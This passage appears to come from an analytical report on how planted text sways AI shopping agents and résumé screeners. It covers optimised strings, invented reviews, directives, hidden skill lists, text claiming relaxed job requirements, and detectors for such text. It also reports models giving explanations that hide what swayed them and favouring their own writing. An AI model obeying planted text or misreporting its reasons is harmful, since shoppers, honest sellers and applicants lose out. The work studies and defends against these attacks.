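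The model almost never recommended the $199 machine without the string, but usually ranked it first when the string was included. In one answer, the model ranked it above a $59 machine, described both as relatively inexpensive, and left out a $29 coffee maker from the same catalogue.

When the researchers shuffled the catalogue, the string raised the $199 machine's rank in only about 40% of 200 runs. A string for an $89 machine, which normally came second, lowered its rank about as often as it raised it. Strings optimised over many different orders worked much better for both machines. But the method requires access to the model's parameters, and Yin and colleagues later found that optimised strings rarely worked on another model.

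A filter can also detect such strings by their perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a language model finds a text. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, then:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ )

A perplexity of 30 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

Later attack programs also optimised for natural wording. *StealthRank* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested one on four small open-weights models. Its texts had average perplexities of 51 to 110, compared with about 1,700 to 196,000 for strings made by Kumar and Lakkaraju's method. A perplexity filter set to catch those strings would miss the fluent texts, and a much stricter one might reject honest listings full of model numbers. A filter for pushy promotional phrases would catch some of the fluent texts, since 10% to 48% of the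 final versions still contained such a phrase. It is less certain how well the texts work, because StealthRank's gains were much smaller when Nimase and colleagues measured them with a different script.

### Made-up reviews

In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested fluent text on a much larger set of products. Their method, CORE, adds text to a listing, and their benchmark covers 15 Amazon categories with 200 products each. For each product, they collected ten search results and tried to promote the last one. A language model drafted the added text and revised it based on the resulting ranking. One version of the text imitated a shopper's reasoning about the alternatives, and another read like a buyer's review.

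The best kind of text put the target in first place in 80.3% of cases and in the top five in 91.4%, averaged over GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3. Optimised strings put it first only about a third of the time. The strings had perplexities in the thousands, while those of the made-up reviews were close to the normal level of about 30.

Like SIREN's 50%, the 80.3% comes from repeated attempts, so a single edit would probably succeed less often. The baseline was 0% partly because the target was always last in the search results and the models largely kept to that order.

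The same researchers advise sellers in their University of Illinois guide to keep any additions truthful. In the experiment, however, a language model wrote accounts of purchases that nobody had made.

### Honest rewriting

In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested whether sellers can gain as much just by presenting a product better. They tried nine kinds of rewriting, such as using simpler language, adopting a more authoritative tone, and adding a summary at the start of the description. They made each rewrite in a single attempt, without feedback from the model that made the recommendations. The tests covered three kinds of product (general retail, video games and books) and three kinds of question answering.

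With GPT-4o mini, only 3 of the 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant improvement. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, none did, and every kind of rewriting lowered the ranking of retail products on average. The most successful method, the summary, raised retail products by an average of 0.36 places with GPT-4o mini. It raised 26% of them, lowered 13% and left 61% where they were. Simply moving a product to the top of the model's input list raised it by 2.77 places.

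These results seem to contradict the 40% gain in visibility that Aggarwal and colleagues found for web pages. Puerto and colleagues point out that the 40% measures how many words of an answer are about a page, and a page can get a longer mention without being ranked higher. The results probably differ from CORE's for other reasons. CORE could invent a buyer's experience and revise the text after seeing the ranking, and it always started from last place.

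Puerto and colleagues also increased the number of sellers using the same method from one in ten to all ten, and the average gain fell steadily to near zero. Sellers who all adopt a method therefore end up roughly where they started, apart from the cost of the rewriting. In the experiment by Nestaas and colleagues, by contrast, sellers who all used directives ended up worse off.

### Popular, discounted or scarce

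Some of the sales talk in product descriptions works on language models as well as people. In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) tested common marketing techniques on lists of ten invented coffee machines, cameras or books. A language model rewrote one product's description to include the technique and paraphrased the other nine so that the first one's style would not stand out. The researchers then asked six models from the Llama, Claude and Mistral families for suggestions, shuffling the products and repeating each experiment 100 times.

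| Technique | Change in the share of answers recommending the product |
|---|---|
| Social proof (many people buy it) | +9.8 to +22.4 points |
| Discount wording | +9.5 to +37.4 points |
| Scarcity (few are left) | −13.5 to −22.6 points |
| Exclusivity (only for select customers) | −16.3 to −46.0 points |

The ranges cover the coffee machines and cameras. Each underlying figure averages only the products that changed significantly (three to eight out of ten for social proof), so the effect on a typical product is smaller. Social proof helped low-ranked products most. It also worked on real Amazon listings. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it raised three laptops' shares of answers from 12% to 30%, from 2% to 13%, and from 12% to 32%.

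Scarcity and exclusivity attract human shoppers, so their negative effect is surprising. The requests were very general, so the model may have judged that a product for a select few does not suit an ordinary shopper. One sentence in the paper lists both techniques among those that help, but the paper's results show the opposite.

The researchers also compared discount wording with a real price cut. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, halving a product's price raised its recommendation rate by an average of 1.3 points in cases where the change was significant. Keeping the price the same but describing it as a discount, of about 26% on average, raised the rate by 22 points for cameras and 37 for coffee machines.

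A more specific request seems to offer some protection. In preliminary tests, Filandrianos and colleagues found that when a shopper gave a price limit, the models mostly sorted the products by price, so the product wording mattered less.

### Sales counts and prestige

A general request for a coffee machine has no correct answer, so a changed recommendation isn't necessarily a worse one. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which one option is better than the others by design. In its shopping task, the best product meets all the shopper's requirements, such as brand, material and colour, and the others each miss one. The researchers added a cue to one of the weaker products and measured how often each model still chose the best. Each task had 200 cases, and the results are averages of three runs.

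| Model | Accuracy before and after a claim of high sales | Accuracy before and after a directive |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% → 62.5% | 86.5% → 40.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% → 55.5% | 92.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% → 66.5% | 86.0% → 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.5% → 71.0% | 89.5% → 88.0% |

The paper reports that the sales claim lowered accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 points. The upper figure is for Gemini 3 Pro, but the two accuracies reported for that model differ by 28.5 points. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without any cue ranged from 72% to 94% across shopping tests, so its smaller changes are weak evidence of an effect. The two Gemini models still differed sharply in their response to the directive, which lowered the older model's accuracy by 46 points but did not lower the newer model's. The sales claim misled both. This agrees with the web-page experiments, where directives affected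 newer models less than claims did.

Prestige had its largest effect in the other two tasks, choosing a research paper and choosing a job applicant. In the research paper task, the correct choice was a paper that reviewers had rated highly and accepted, and the alternatives were borderline rejections. Adding a famous institution to one of the weaker papers lowered accuracy by 10 points for GPT-4o, 17 for DeepSeek-R1, 32.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38 for Gemini 3 Pro. The study's text gives 32.5 as the maximum and attributes it to the wrong Gemini model. In the shopping task, a made-up prestigious brand lowered accuracy by only 5.5 to 10 points.

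Cues matter most when the options are closely matched. In the hiring task, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by up to 23.5 points when the best applicant met just one more of three criteria than the others. When the best applicant met two more, the model chose that applicant at least 98% of the time, with or without a cue. A test with one obviously superior option can therefore make a vulnerable system look safe.

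### Agents that complete the purchase

An agent that completes a purchase picks a single product, so even a small bias can decide the sale. Allouah and colleagues measured such biases in their mock shop by randomly varying each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels, in 500 arrangements for each of eight product categories. They then fitted a model of the agent's choice:

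P(agent picks product j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

Uⱼ is the attractiveness of product j, the sum of separate contributions from its position, price, rating and so on. The denominator sums over all eight products on the page.

For GPT-4.1, being in the top row adds 1.045 to U, and being in the first column rather than the last adds 1.122. If all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left one about 37% of the time and the bottom-right one about 4%, compared with 12.5% each without position bias. Claude Sonnet 4 also favours the top row, but it favours the middle columns. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top when Google replaced the preview version with the official release, so a software update could change a seller's sales overnight.

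The agents also missed small but real advantages. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical alternatives, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. Larger differences reduced these errors.

When a seller's AI used data on competitors' sales to rewrite a product's description once, the product's share of purchases increased significantly in 25% of the experiments. The average increase was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. That is small compared with CORE's results, but for a product with an average share of 12.5%, 6 points would mean almost 50% more sales.

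The agents favoured products with the shop's "Overall Pick" label and penalised those marked "Sponsored". Caution about advertising is reasonable, but this penalty applies only to disclosed advertising, so a seller who plants promotional text in a product description avoids it.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes an open-source environment from Microsoft in which sellers also have agents, unlike the mock shop, where listings cannot respond to the shopping agent. In its simulated markets, customers' assistants look for food and restaurants' agents send them proposals. The experiments compare psychological persuasion, fake credentials and prompt injection, with few competitors and with many, and test whether the order of proposals affects which ones the assistants favour. A restaurant can put a false award in a proposal as easily as on its menu page, so sellers' agents give planted text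 another route to the buyer.

### When a cue is evidence

A model does not make a mistake every time it responds to a sales figure. If many people buy a kettle and few return it, that is some evidence that the kettle is good. How much weight a claim deserves depends on how much more often it accompanies good products than poor ones:

odds after the claim = odds before × P(claim | good) / P(claim | poor)

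Suppose that half of all kettles are good, and that the shop's own sales counts show 40% of good kettles but only 20% of poor ones selling more than 10,000 a month. A kettle with sales above that mark then has a 67% chance of being good. Now suppose that sellers write the figure themselves and nobody checks it. If sellers of good and poor kettles are equally likely to claim 10,000 sales, a kettle with that claim still has a 50% chance of being good. If sellers of poor kettles make the claim more often, it should lower the chance below 50%.

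A shopping agent has to consider who supplied a sales figure as well as the figure itself. This disadvantages honest sellers, because the agent can't tell their true figures from false ones unless the shop publishes its own count. An unchecked claim is more informative if the shop regularly catches and punishes false ones. Even a verified count is imperfect evidence of quality, since sales also depend on price, advertising and earlier AI recommendations.

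Whether a recommendation is a mistake also depends on what the user asked for. In the shopping task of Tang, Zhang and colleagues, choosing the popular product is a mistake even if the sales figure is true, because the product lacks something the shopper asked for. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*. When a user asks for the paper that best addresses a question, they count it as bias if a model changes its choice because of the authors' prestige. They would not count it as bias if the user had asked for highly cited work.

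Researchers gave eight models ten papers per question and swapped details such as journals and citation counts between prestigious and obscure papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged. The recommendation changed in 39% of cases. They ran each case only once, so some of the changes are probably random. Inflating the details of mid-ranking papers had much less effect. The models chose those papers 27.1% of the time, compared with an expected 25.6%.

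The models' explanations were a poor guide to what had influenced them. When the models weren't warned about prestige, 31.6% of their explanations mentioned it, and swapping the prestige details changed 44.2% of recommendations. When Jinadu and colleagues told the models to judge only the abstract, mentions fell to 7.6%, but 31.4% of recommendations still changed. Similarly, a shopping agent that explains its choice without mentioning a sales claim may still have relied on it. Rerunning the same task with only the claim removed is a better test.

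An invented choice between two kettles illustrates the cost to a shopper. The Ossel costs more than the Venlow but has a better rating, and the shopper would pay $2 for each extra tenth of a star. Filandrianos and colleagues estimate that social proof makes up for an average of 0.27 stars, so the last column adds that amount to the Venlow's rating.

| | Ossel | Venlow | Venlow with an invented sales claim |
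|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $48 | $42 | $42 |
| Rating | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.2, treated as 4.47 |
| Value of the rating above 4.0 stars | $12 | $4 | $9.40 |
| Value minus price | −$36 | −$38 | −$32.60 |

The Ossel costs $6 more than the Venlow, but its quality is worth $8 more, so it is the better buy by $2. The claim leads the agent to treat the Venlow as better by $3.40 and buy it instead.

In this example, the claim can cost a shopper at most $5.40, the value of 0.27 stars, because it can't get a kettle chosen if it is further behind than that. The seller, however, gains a whole sale each time the claim changes the choice. Other kinds of planted text can harm a shopper more in a single purchase. For example, Kumar and Lakkaraju's string put a $199 coffee machine at the top of a list of affordable ones.

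## Résumés and hiring screens

Job applicants usually can't test drafts on an employer's system, so most experiments on hiring screens measure what a single untested addition does.

### One altered résumé in ten

Baxi and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini to rank all ten invented résumés for an IT support job. In the equal pools, every applicant had five years of experience, the minimum in the job advertisement. The researchers then added one sentence to one résumé, either claiming that the candidate was exceptionally well qualified or directing the model to rate the candidate above everyone else, whatever the résumé contained. They compared the rankings with and without the sentence over 100 rounds, shuffling the résumés each time.

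| Model | Planted text | Average rank gain | Rounds in which the résumé rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claim | 4.2 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Directive | 4.1 | 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Claim | 0.6 | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Directive | 2.4 | 60% |

A gain of four places is close to the maximum. The figures appear to be averages over all ten résumés, each altered in turn, so the average starting place was 5.5 and the largest possible average gain was 4.5. With DeepSeek-V3.2, either sentence put almost any résumé at or near the top.

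With GPT-4o-mini, the claim raised the résumé by an average of 0.6 places, but most applicants would have gained nothing from it. The résumé rose in only 7.4% of rounds, so those rises must have averaged more than eight places.

In the mixed pools, five applicants had ten years of experience and the other five had five years. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the directive raised the less experienced applicants by an average of 6.5 places and the claim by 3.0. With GPT-4o-mini, the directive raised them by 2.6 places and the claim had almost no effect.

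Baxi and colleagues understate the directive's effect on DeepSeek-V3.2 when they write that weaker candidates "occasionally" passed stronger ones. The five weaker applicants out of ten could start no lower than eighth on average, so a gain of 6.5 places took them to an average of 1.5 or better, ahead of nearly everyone with twice their experience. The claim was less reliable, raising a weaker applicant in only 41% of rounds, but those rises averaged at least seven places.

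One likely reason is that the two groups differed so little. Every applicant met the five-year requirement and the résumés shared a template, so the model had little more than years of experience to weigh against the added sentence. In real life, a stronger applicant usually has better evidence in several parts of the résumé. In the hiring task of Tang, Zhang and colleagues, cues likewise misled GPT-4o mainly when the best applicant was only slightly better than the others. Baxi and colleagues did not test whether their sentences could help an applicant who lacked the required experience.

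### When many applicants do it

The gains shrank as the researchers altered more résumés in the same pool. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the gains were close to zero once about 80% of the résumés contained the text.

Much of this is arithmetic. Suppose a model puts all k altered résumés above the rest of an otherwise equal pool of ten. The altered résumés then fill places 1 to k, which average (k + 1)/2, so their average gain is:

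5.5 − (k + 1)/2 = (10 − k)/2

The unaltered résumés fill the remaining places and drop by an average of k/2.

| Altered résumés | Average change for an altered résumé | Average change for an unaltered résumé |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| 8 | +1 | −4 |
| 10 | 0 | – |

The measured effect seems to have fallen faster than this. With eight altered résumés, the formula still gives a gain of one place, and many of the eight would rise at least a little, but hardly any did in the experiment. DeepSeek-V3.2 probably also gave the sentence less weight once most résumés had it.

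Applicants may still have an incentive to plant text when many others do, as Nestaas and colleagues found with sellers' directives. Baxi and colleagues compare each altered résumé with a pool in which nobody plants text, but real applicants can't control what others do. In the simple model, if m others plant text, an applicant who abstains ranks (m + 11)/2 on average, and one who joins them ranks (m + 2)/2. Planting text therefore improves the applicant's average rank by 4.5 places, whatever the value of m. The incentive weakens only if the AI model begins to ignore the text.

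Real applicant pools are probably near the top of the table for hidden text, since Zhang and colleagues detected it in only about 1% of résumés. Visible self-praise, by contrast, is so common in résumés that one more sentence of it may make little difference.

### The applicant just above the cut-off

A higher ranking helps an applicant only if it leads to an interview. In a hypothetical example, an employer interviews the four applicants with the highest scores. Brandt, who ranks sixth, adds a hidden list of skills to the résumé, which raises the score the model gives it by four points.

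| Applicant | Score before | Place before | Score after | Place after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okafor | 88 | 1 | 88 | 1 |
| Lindqvist | 81 | 2 | 81 | 2 |
| Marsh | 77 | 3 | 77 | 3 |
| Teller | 74 | 4 | 74 | 5 (no interview) |
| Iyer | 73 | 5 | 73 | 6 |
| Brandt | 71 | 6 | 75 | 4 (interview) |

Brandt takes Teller's interview. Iyer also drops a place but had no interview to lose. The same four points would have made no difference to Okafor, who already had an interview, or to an applicant with a score of 65. When the number of interviews is fixed, each applicant who gets one through planted text displaces one other person. Teller's résumé and score are the same in both cases, so no one could tell what happened from Teller's file.

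Such small differences in score are unreliable even when nobody plants anything. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote five versions of a résumé for each of 102 invented candidates, using formats such as bullet points, paragraphs and more polished prose. They checked that the qualifications stayed the same, then had six small open-weights models score every résumé. Changing the presentation of both résumés in a pair changed the result of the comparison in 29% to 46% of cases, depending on the model.

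Some of those changes are harmless, because the candidates in a fifth of the pairs were equally strong by design, and a move from a tie to a narrow lead counts as a change. But even Llama 3.1 8B, which was best at identifying the stronger candidate and did so 78% of the time, changed 30% of its decisions. An employer who finds the hidden list in Brandt's résumé would therefore need to run the screen several times with the list and several times without it to tell whether the list changed the interview decision.

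### Text that relaxes the job requirements

Mu and colleagues used more realistic material: 150 pairs of LinkedIn profiles and job postings from 14 fields. They paired each profile with jobs that an embedding model rated as similar, to imitate people applying for work that roughly suits them. They then added one of four kinds of text:

- a directive to treat the candidate as a strong match
- a hidden list of keywords from the job posting
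- hidden work experience that the candidate did not have
- hidden text stating that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements

Each kind of planted text appeared in four positions: the start of the profile's "About" section, the end of that section, a short field such as the name or current job, and the end of the résumé. On average, the text moved the candidate into a higher class in 91% of cases with GPT-5 and 95% with GPT-5 mini, both set to minimal reasoning. With GPT-5 mini set to high reasoning, the figure was 21%.

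Relaxing the requirements was the most effective method in 9 of the 12 model configurations. With GPT-4o mini, it succeeded in 97.5% of cases, compared with 6.6% for the keyword list. This is probably because the keywords add only a little evidence for one candidate, while the relaxed requirements lower the standard enough for even a weak candidate to meet it. However, this category doesn't test false claims alone, because the added text also told the model to accept all applicants.

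An applicant has no authority to change a job's requirements, but a model that receives the posting and the résumé in one prompt may still follow a résumé's request to change them. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. Their tests distinguish interpreting the evidence in a résumé, which a screener has to do, from waiving a requirement or approving an exception, which only certain people should be able to do. Marking résumé text off from the instructions and stating who could change the rules reduced compliance with requests embedded in résumés from about 96% to below 6%, although the benefit varied between models.

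Planted requests can also affect the explanation a recruiter reads. Roy and colleagues found cases in which the decision, the assessment of individual qualifications and the stated reasons no longer agreed. This sometimes happened even when the decision stayed the same, so comparing only the decisions would miss those cases.

In Mu and colleagues' tests, planted text was most effective in short fields, such as the name or job title, in six of the 12 configurations, and at the end of the résumé in four. These figures don't support their conclusion that the end of the résumé is consistently the most effective position. Employers who check only the main text could miss text planted in the short fields.

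A higher class is not always a mistake, because people also disagree about who suits a job. Three annotators with hiring experience all chose the same class for only 20 of 61 pairs, and in 19 of those they agreed that the candidate was unsuitable. The models rated about 5% of these 19 as potential or strong matches without planted text, and 42% with it.

Differences in success rate between models are harder to interpret because the models also differ in strictness. Planted text can't raise a candidate whom the model already rates a strong match, so it has more room to succeed with a strict model. On the same 463 pairs, a small DeepSeek model rated 80% of candidates as at least potential matches, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 20% that way.

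### Does reasoning protect a screen?

On web pages, Luo and Chen found that two models were easier to fool when they reasoned before answering. In Mu and colleagues' résumé tests, reasoning mostly had the opposite effect. This table gives the success rates of each kind of text with less and then more reasoning:

| Planted text | Qwen3 8B (off → on) | GPT OSS 120B (low → high) | GPT-5 mini (minimal → high) |
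|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 32.5% → 23.3% | 16.2% → 11.9% | 92.3% → 20.6% |
| Keyword list | 22.5% → 14.3% | 8.5% → 7.3% | 93.7% → 9.1% |
| Invented experience | 46.2% → 32.8% | 21.3% → 28.7% | 97.1% → 16.6% |
| Relaxed requirements | 81.2% → 67.7% | 74.1% → 66.2% | 95.9% → 38.1% |

A possible explanation is that reasoning helps the model notice instructions that don't belong in a résumé, but also leads it to give plausible claims more weight because it considers them as evidence. If so, more reasoning would make the instructions less effective and leave the claims at least as effective as before.

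Only GPT OSS 120B, an open-weights model from OpenAI, partly fits that prediction. With more reasoning, it resisted directives slightly better but accepted invented experience more often. In the other two models, reasoning reduced the effect of keyword lists and invented experience about as much as that of directives, or more, so the simple form of the explanation fails.

Whether the text looks out of place may matter more. The invented experience in these tests was in hidden page code, carried labels that marked it as hidden, and closely matched the job's keywords, so a model that reasons had a chance to notice those signs. Luo and Chen changed only a brand name on an otherwise genuine page, which left much less to notice. A screener can also compare a résumé with a list of requirements, which a request for a good kettle doesn't provide. Neither study directly tested whether it matters how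 obvious the planted text is. That would require testing obvious and well-disguised claims in the same résumés, with reasoning switched on and off.

The comparisons also have weaknesses. The figures for Qwen3 8B without reasoning are all multiples of 1/80, which suggests they come from 20 candidate-job pairs instead of 150. Mu and colleagues describe the prompting for GPT-5 mini as "basic" at minimal reasoning and "advanced" at high reasoning, but they also report using a shared prompt. If the prompts differed, reasoning may not account for the whole drop from 95% to 21%. Relying on reasoning to catch a false job entry that looks like the rest of a résumé would be unwise.

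### Résumés written by AI

An applicant can gain an advantage without hiding or inventing anything. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. Nine language models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, based on the rest of its text. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one.

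The researchers measure self-preference as the difference between the two selection rates. If a model chooses its own summary with probability p, the bias is:

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A bias of 82% means that the model chose its own summary 91% of the time. After statistical adjustment for length, tone and other features of the writing, the bias ranged from 67% to 82% in the five larger commercial and open models. It was much smaller in two small models and absent in the smallest.

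The adjustment can't remove quality differences that those features don't capture. Xu and colleagues also had people compare some of the summaries. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own versions even where the people preferred the human-written one. This check was small, with three people judging 30 pairs for each comparison.

The term "self-preference" may be too narrow, because much of the effect could be a preference for AI writing in general. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries, but after the adjustment its bias was only 12% against GPT-4o and 15.5% against Llama. An applicant may therefore benefit from using any capable model, even without knowing which one the employer uses.

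Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool contained two versions of five candidates' résumés, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary written by the screening model. The model chose four of the ten. The paper reports that the versions with AI summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. The paper also uses "more likely" for differences in percentage points, so it is unclear how many places this represents. If 60% is a ratio, the versions with AI summaries would take about 2.5 of the four places, compared with two in an even split. If it is the difference between the two versions' chances of selection, they would take 3.5.

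The paper proposes two fixes. One is to instruct the screening model to judge only the résumé's content and ignore whether a person or an AI wrote it. The other is to add two small models that show little self-preference, and use the majority vote of all three.

| Screening model | Original bias | With the instruction | With the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
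| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

*AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026), a summary from the Robert H. Smith School of Business at the university where Xu is a doctoral candidate, says both strategies cut the bias by more than half, but the instruction did so only for Llama.

The majority vote reduced bias by 60% to 71%, but lower bias doesn't prove better judgement. Replacing the two small models with coin tosses would cut any bias by 50%, because the tosses would often outvote the main model at random. The paper's results for the voting panels cover only bias, so an employer would also need to check that the panel still chooses the stronger candidate when two people's qualifications differ.

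### The missing evidence on hiring

No study found so far measures whether planted text, or a preference for AI writing, has changed who gets an interview or a job through a system in real use. Baxi and colleagues studied only the ranking, and Xu and colleagues simulated the shortlist. Zhang and colleagues worked with real résumés and a recruitment software company's production systems, but they did not evaluate how often the hidden text succeeded in those systems.

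The effect in practice could be smaller or larger than in the experiments. Software that sorts résumés into fields might discard a stray sentence of praise, but it could put a hidden list of skills into the skills field, where keyword matching would count it. Recruiters may reject an undeserving applicant after reading the résumé, but they are less likely to go back for an applicant who just missed the shortlist.

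An employer with saved applications could begin to find out whether anyone has got an interview or a job because of hidden text. For each résumé found to contain such text, the employer could rerun the screen on the whole applicant pool several times with and without it, keeping everything else the same, to see how often the text changes the shortlist. The employer could then compare those cases with its interview and hiring records.

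## Checking documents for hidden text

The basic check for hidden text, such as the list of skills in Brandt's résumé, is to compare the displayed page with the extracted text. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that do this and tested them on résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that now uses both.

### Two detectors for résumés

The cascade detector starts with four rules about the appearance of each piece of text:

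| Property | The rule flags text if |
|---|---|
| Font size | It is smaller than 4 points |
| Colour | Its distance from the background colour is below 15 |
| Pixel variation | The brightness of the pixels in its area has a standard deviation below 3 |
| Ink | Less than 1.5% of its area differs from the background |

Software stores a colour as amounts of red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. The distance between two colours is:

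√( (R₁ − R₂)² + (G₁ − G₂)² + (B₁ − B₂)² )

Black has a distance of about 442 from white. Text with the colour (250, 250, 250) looks white to most people, and its distance from white is √75, or about 8.7, so the rule flags it. The pixel and ink rules use the page as the computer draws it, so they can catch transparent text whose stored colour looks normal.

About 2% of résumés contain a passage that breaks a rule. GPT-5 then receives only those passages and classifies each as an attempt to manipulate the screening or an accident of layout.

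The visual detector has GPT-5 compare images of all the pages with the full extracted text, then report which text is missing from the images and whether someone seems to have hidden it on purpose. Because it uses no rules, it can catch a hiding method that the four rules don't cover, but the model has to process every résumé in full.

| | Cascade detector | Visual detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 86.1% | 92.7% |
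| Average time per résumé | 1.35 seconds | 24.8 seconds |
| Average cost per résumé | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |
| Cost of about 200,000 résumés | $20 | $2,680 |

Precision is the share of flagged résumés that really contain hidden text meant to manipulate the screening. To estimate it, Zhang and colleagues ran both detectors on 62,029 résumés and checked some of the results by hand:

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
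|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Cascade detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Visual detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The cascade detector's precision is (517 + 0.60 × 276) / 793, or 86.1%, and the visual detector's is (517 + 41) / 602, or 92.7%.

The detectors raise false alarms for different reasons. The cascade detector wrongly flags design features such as decorative text in the background colour, watermark fragments left by conversion software, and oddly formatted headers and footers. The visual detector sometimes reports visible text as hidden, especially in long documents, because the model makes errors when comparing many pages with a long text.

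Long documents also cause the visual detector to time out. Mostly for this reason, the comparison leaves out about a quarter of the 83,277 résumés, so the 92.7% figure covers only the rest. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing one page at a time.

An employer could run the visual detector only on the 793 résumés that the cascade detector flagged, which would cost about $11, compared with about $830 for all 62,029. When both detectors flag a résumé, it almost certainly contains hidden text. When they disagree, a person still needs to check the résumé, since most of those that only the cascade detector flagged did contain hidden text. Both detectors show the suspicious passage, so the check doesn't take long.

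### How many résumés contain hidden text

Zhang and colleagues used the cascade detector to measure how common hidden text is. It flagged 2,030 of 196,682 résumés (1.03%). Claims made up 90.5% of the cases in one of their two collections and 95.7% in the other, and the most common kind was a list of skills. Only about one résumé in 1,400 contained a hidden directive, and none contained the optimised strings used in much academic research.

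The 1.03% figure includes false alarms. Multiplying it by the cascade detector's precision of 86.1% gives 0.89%. The detector also missed the 41 genuine cases that only the visual detector found, and adding misses in the same proportion raises the estimate to about 0.94%. That is still below 1.03%, which the paper calls a conservative lower bound because the detector must have missed some cases.

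The true rate would reach 1.03% only if both detectors missed about 69 cases among the 61,151 résumés that neither flagged, or roughly one in 890. Finding none in a check of 100 of those résumés can't settle whether they did, because that result is compatible with any miss rate from zero to 3%, and 3% would mean about 1,800 more cases. Since 1.03% may be too high or too low, "about 1%" is a fair summary, but calling 1.03% a lower bound isn't justified.

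The trend is also less clear than the paper's abstract suggests when it says that hidden text has become noticeably more common over the past one to two years. In the 2019 to 2025 collection, the rate was between 0.6% and 0.8% through 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the other collection, it fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants have become more cautious as employers have learned about the trick.

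Kingery (2026), in the Duke University press release *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, reports that the estimated number of altered résumés on one hireEZ product rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. If the share of résumés that were altered fell by a third over the same period, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold. Recruiters therefore have more altered résumés to deal with, but the average applicant has not become more likely to submit one.

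Applicants were hiding text in résumés well before employers used language models. In the 2019 cases, the hidden text is mostly lists of skills and copied job requirements, probably meant for older software that searched for keywords.

Other estimates vary widely. Fortune (2025) reports a survey by the hiring-software company Greenhouse in which 41% of US job seekers admitted to using prompt injections or hidden text. *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025) reports that Greenhouse finds such tricks in only 1% of applications. Both figures could be right if many people use the tricks in just one of dozens of applications. Some respondents may also have understood the question more broadly.

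The staffing firm ManpowerGroup detects hidden text in around 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). That count may include harmless text. But the four rules flagged only about 2% of hireEZ's résumés even before GPT-5 removed the harmless cases, so ManpowerGroup probably also has different applicants or a much broader test for hidden text.

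Hidden text in a résumé doesn't prove that the applicant put it there, which matters for how an employer treats a flagged applicant. An executive at ManpowerGroup told Dodds that recruiters or résumé-sending services may add it, and Kingery notes that some applicants may have used a template that already contained it.

### Why rare cases cause so many false alarms

Many companies sell or give away general prompt-injection detectors, which examine text for signs of an attack. Zhang and colleagues tested three on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text. The last two columns follow from their results:

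| Detector | Altered résumés found | Precision | Total flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 87 | 0.9% | about 9,700 | about 9,600 |
| PromptArmor | 7 | 58.3% | 12 | 5 |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 45.5% | 11 | 6 |

DataSentinel's recall, the share of altered résumés it found, was 87%, but it flagged nearly every résumé. Picking 9,700 résumés at random would have found more, about 97 of the 100 altered ones. Most of the résumés PromptArmor flagged had been altered, but an employer who relied on it would have missed 93 of the 100.

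Even a much better detector would struggle, because altered résumés are so rare. If a share π of résumés is altered, and the detector flags a share r of the altered résumés and a share f of the honest ones, then:

precision = πr / ( πr + (1 − π)f )

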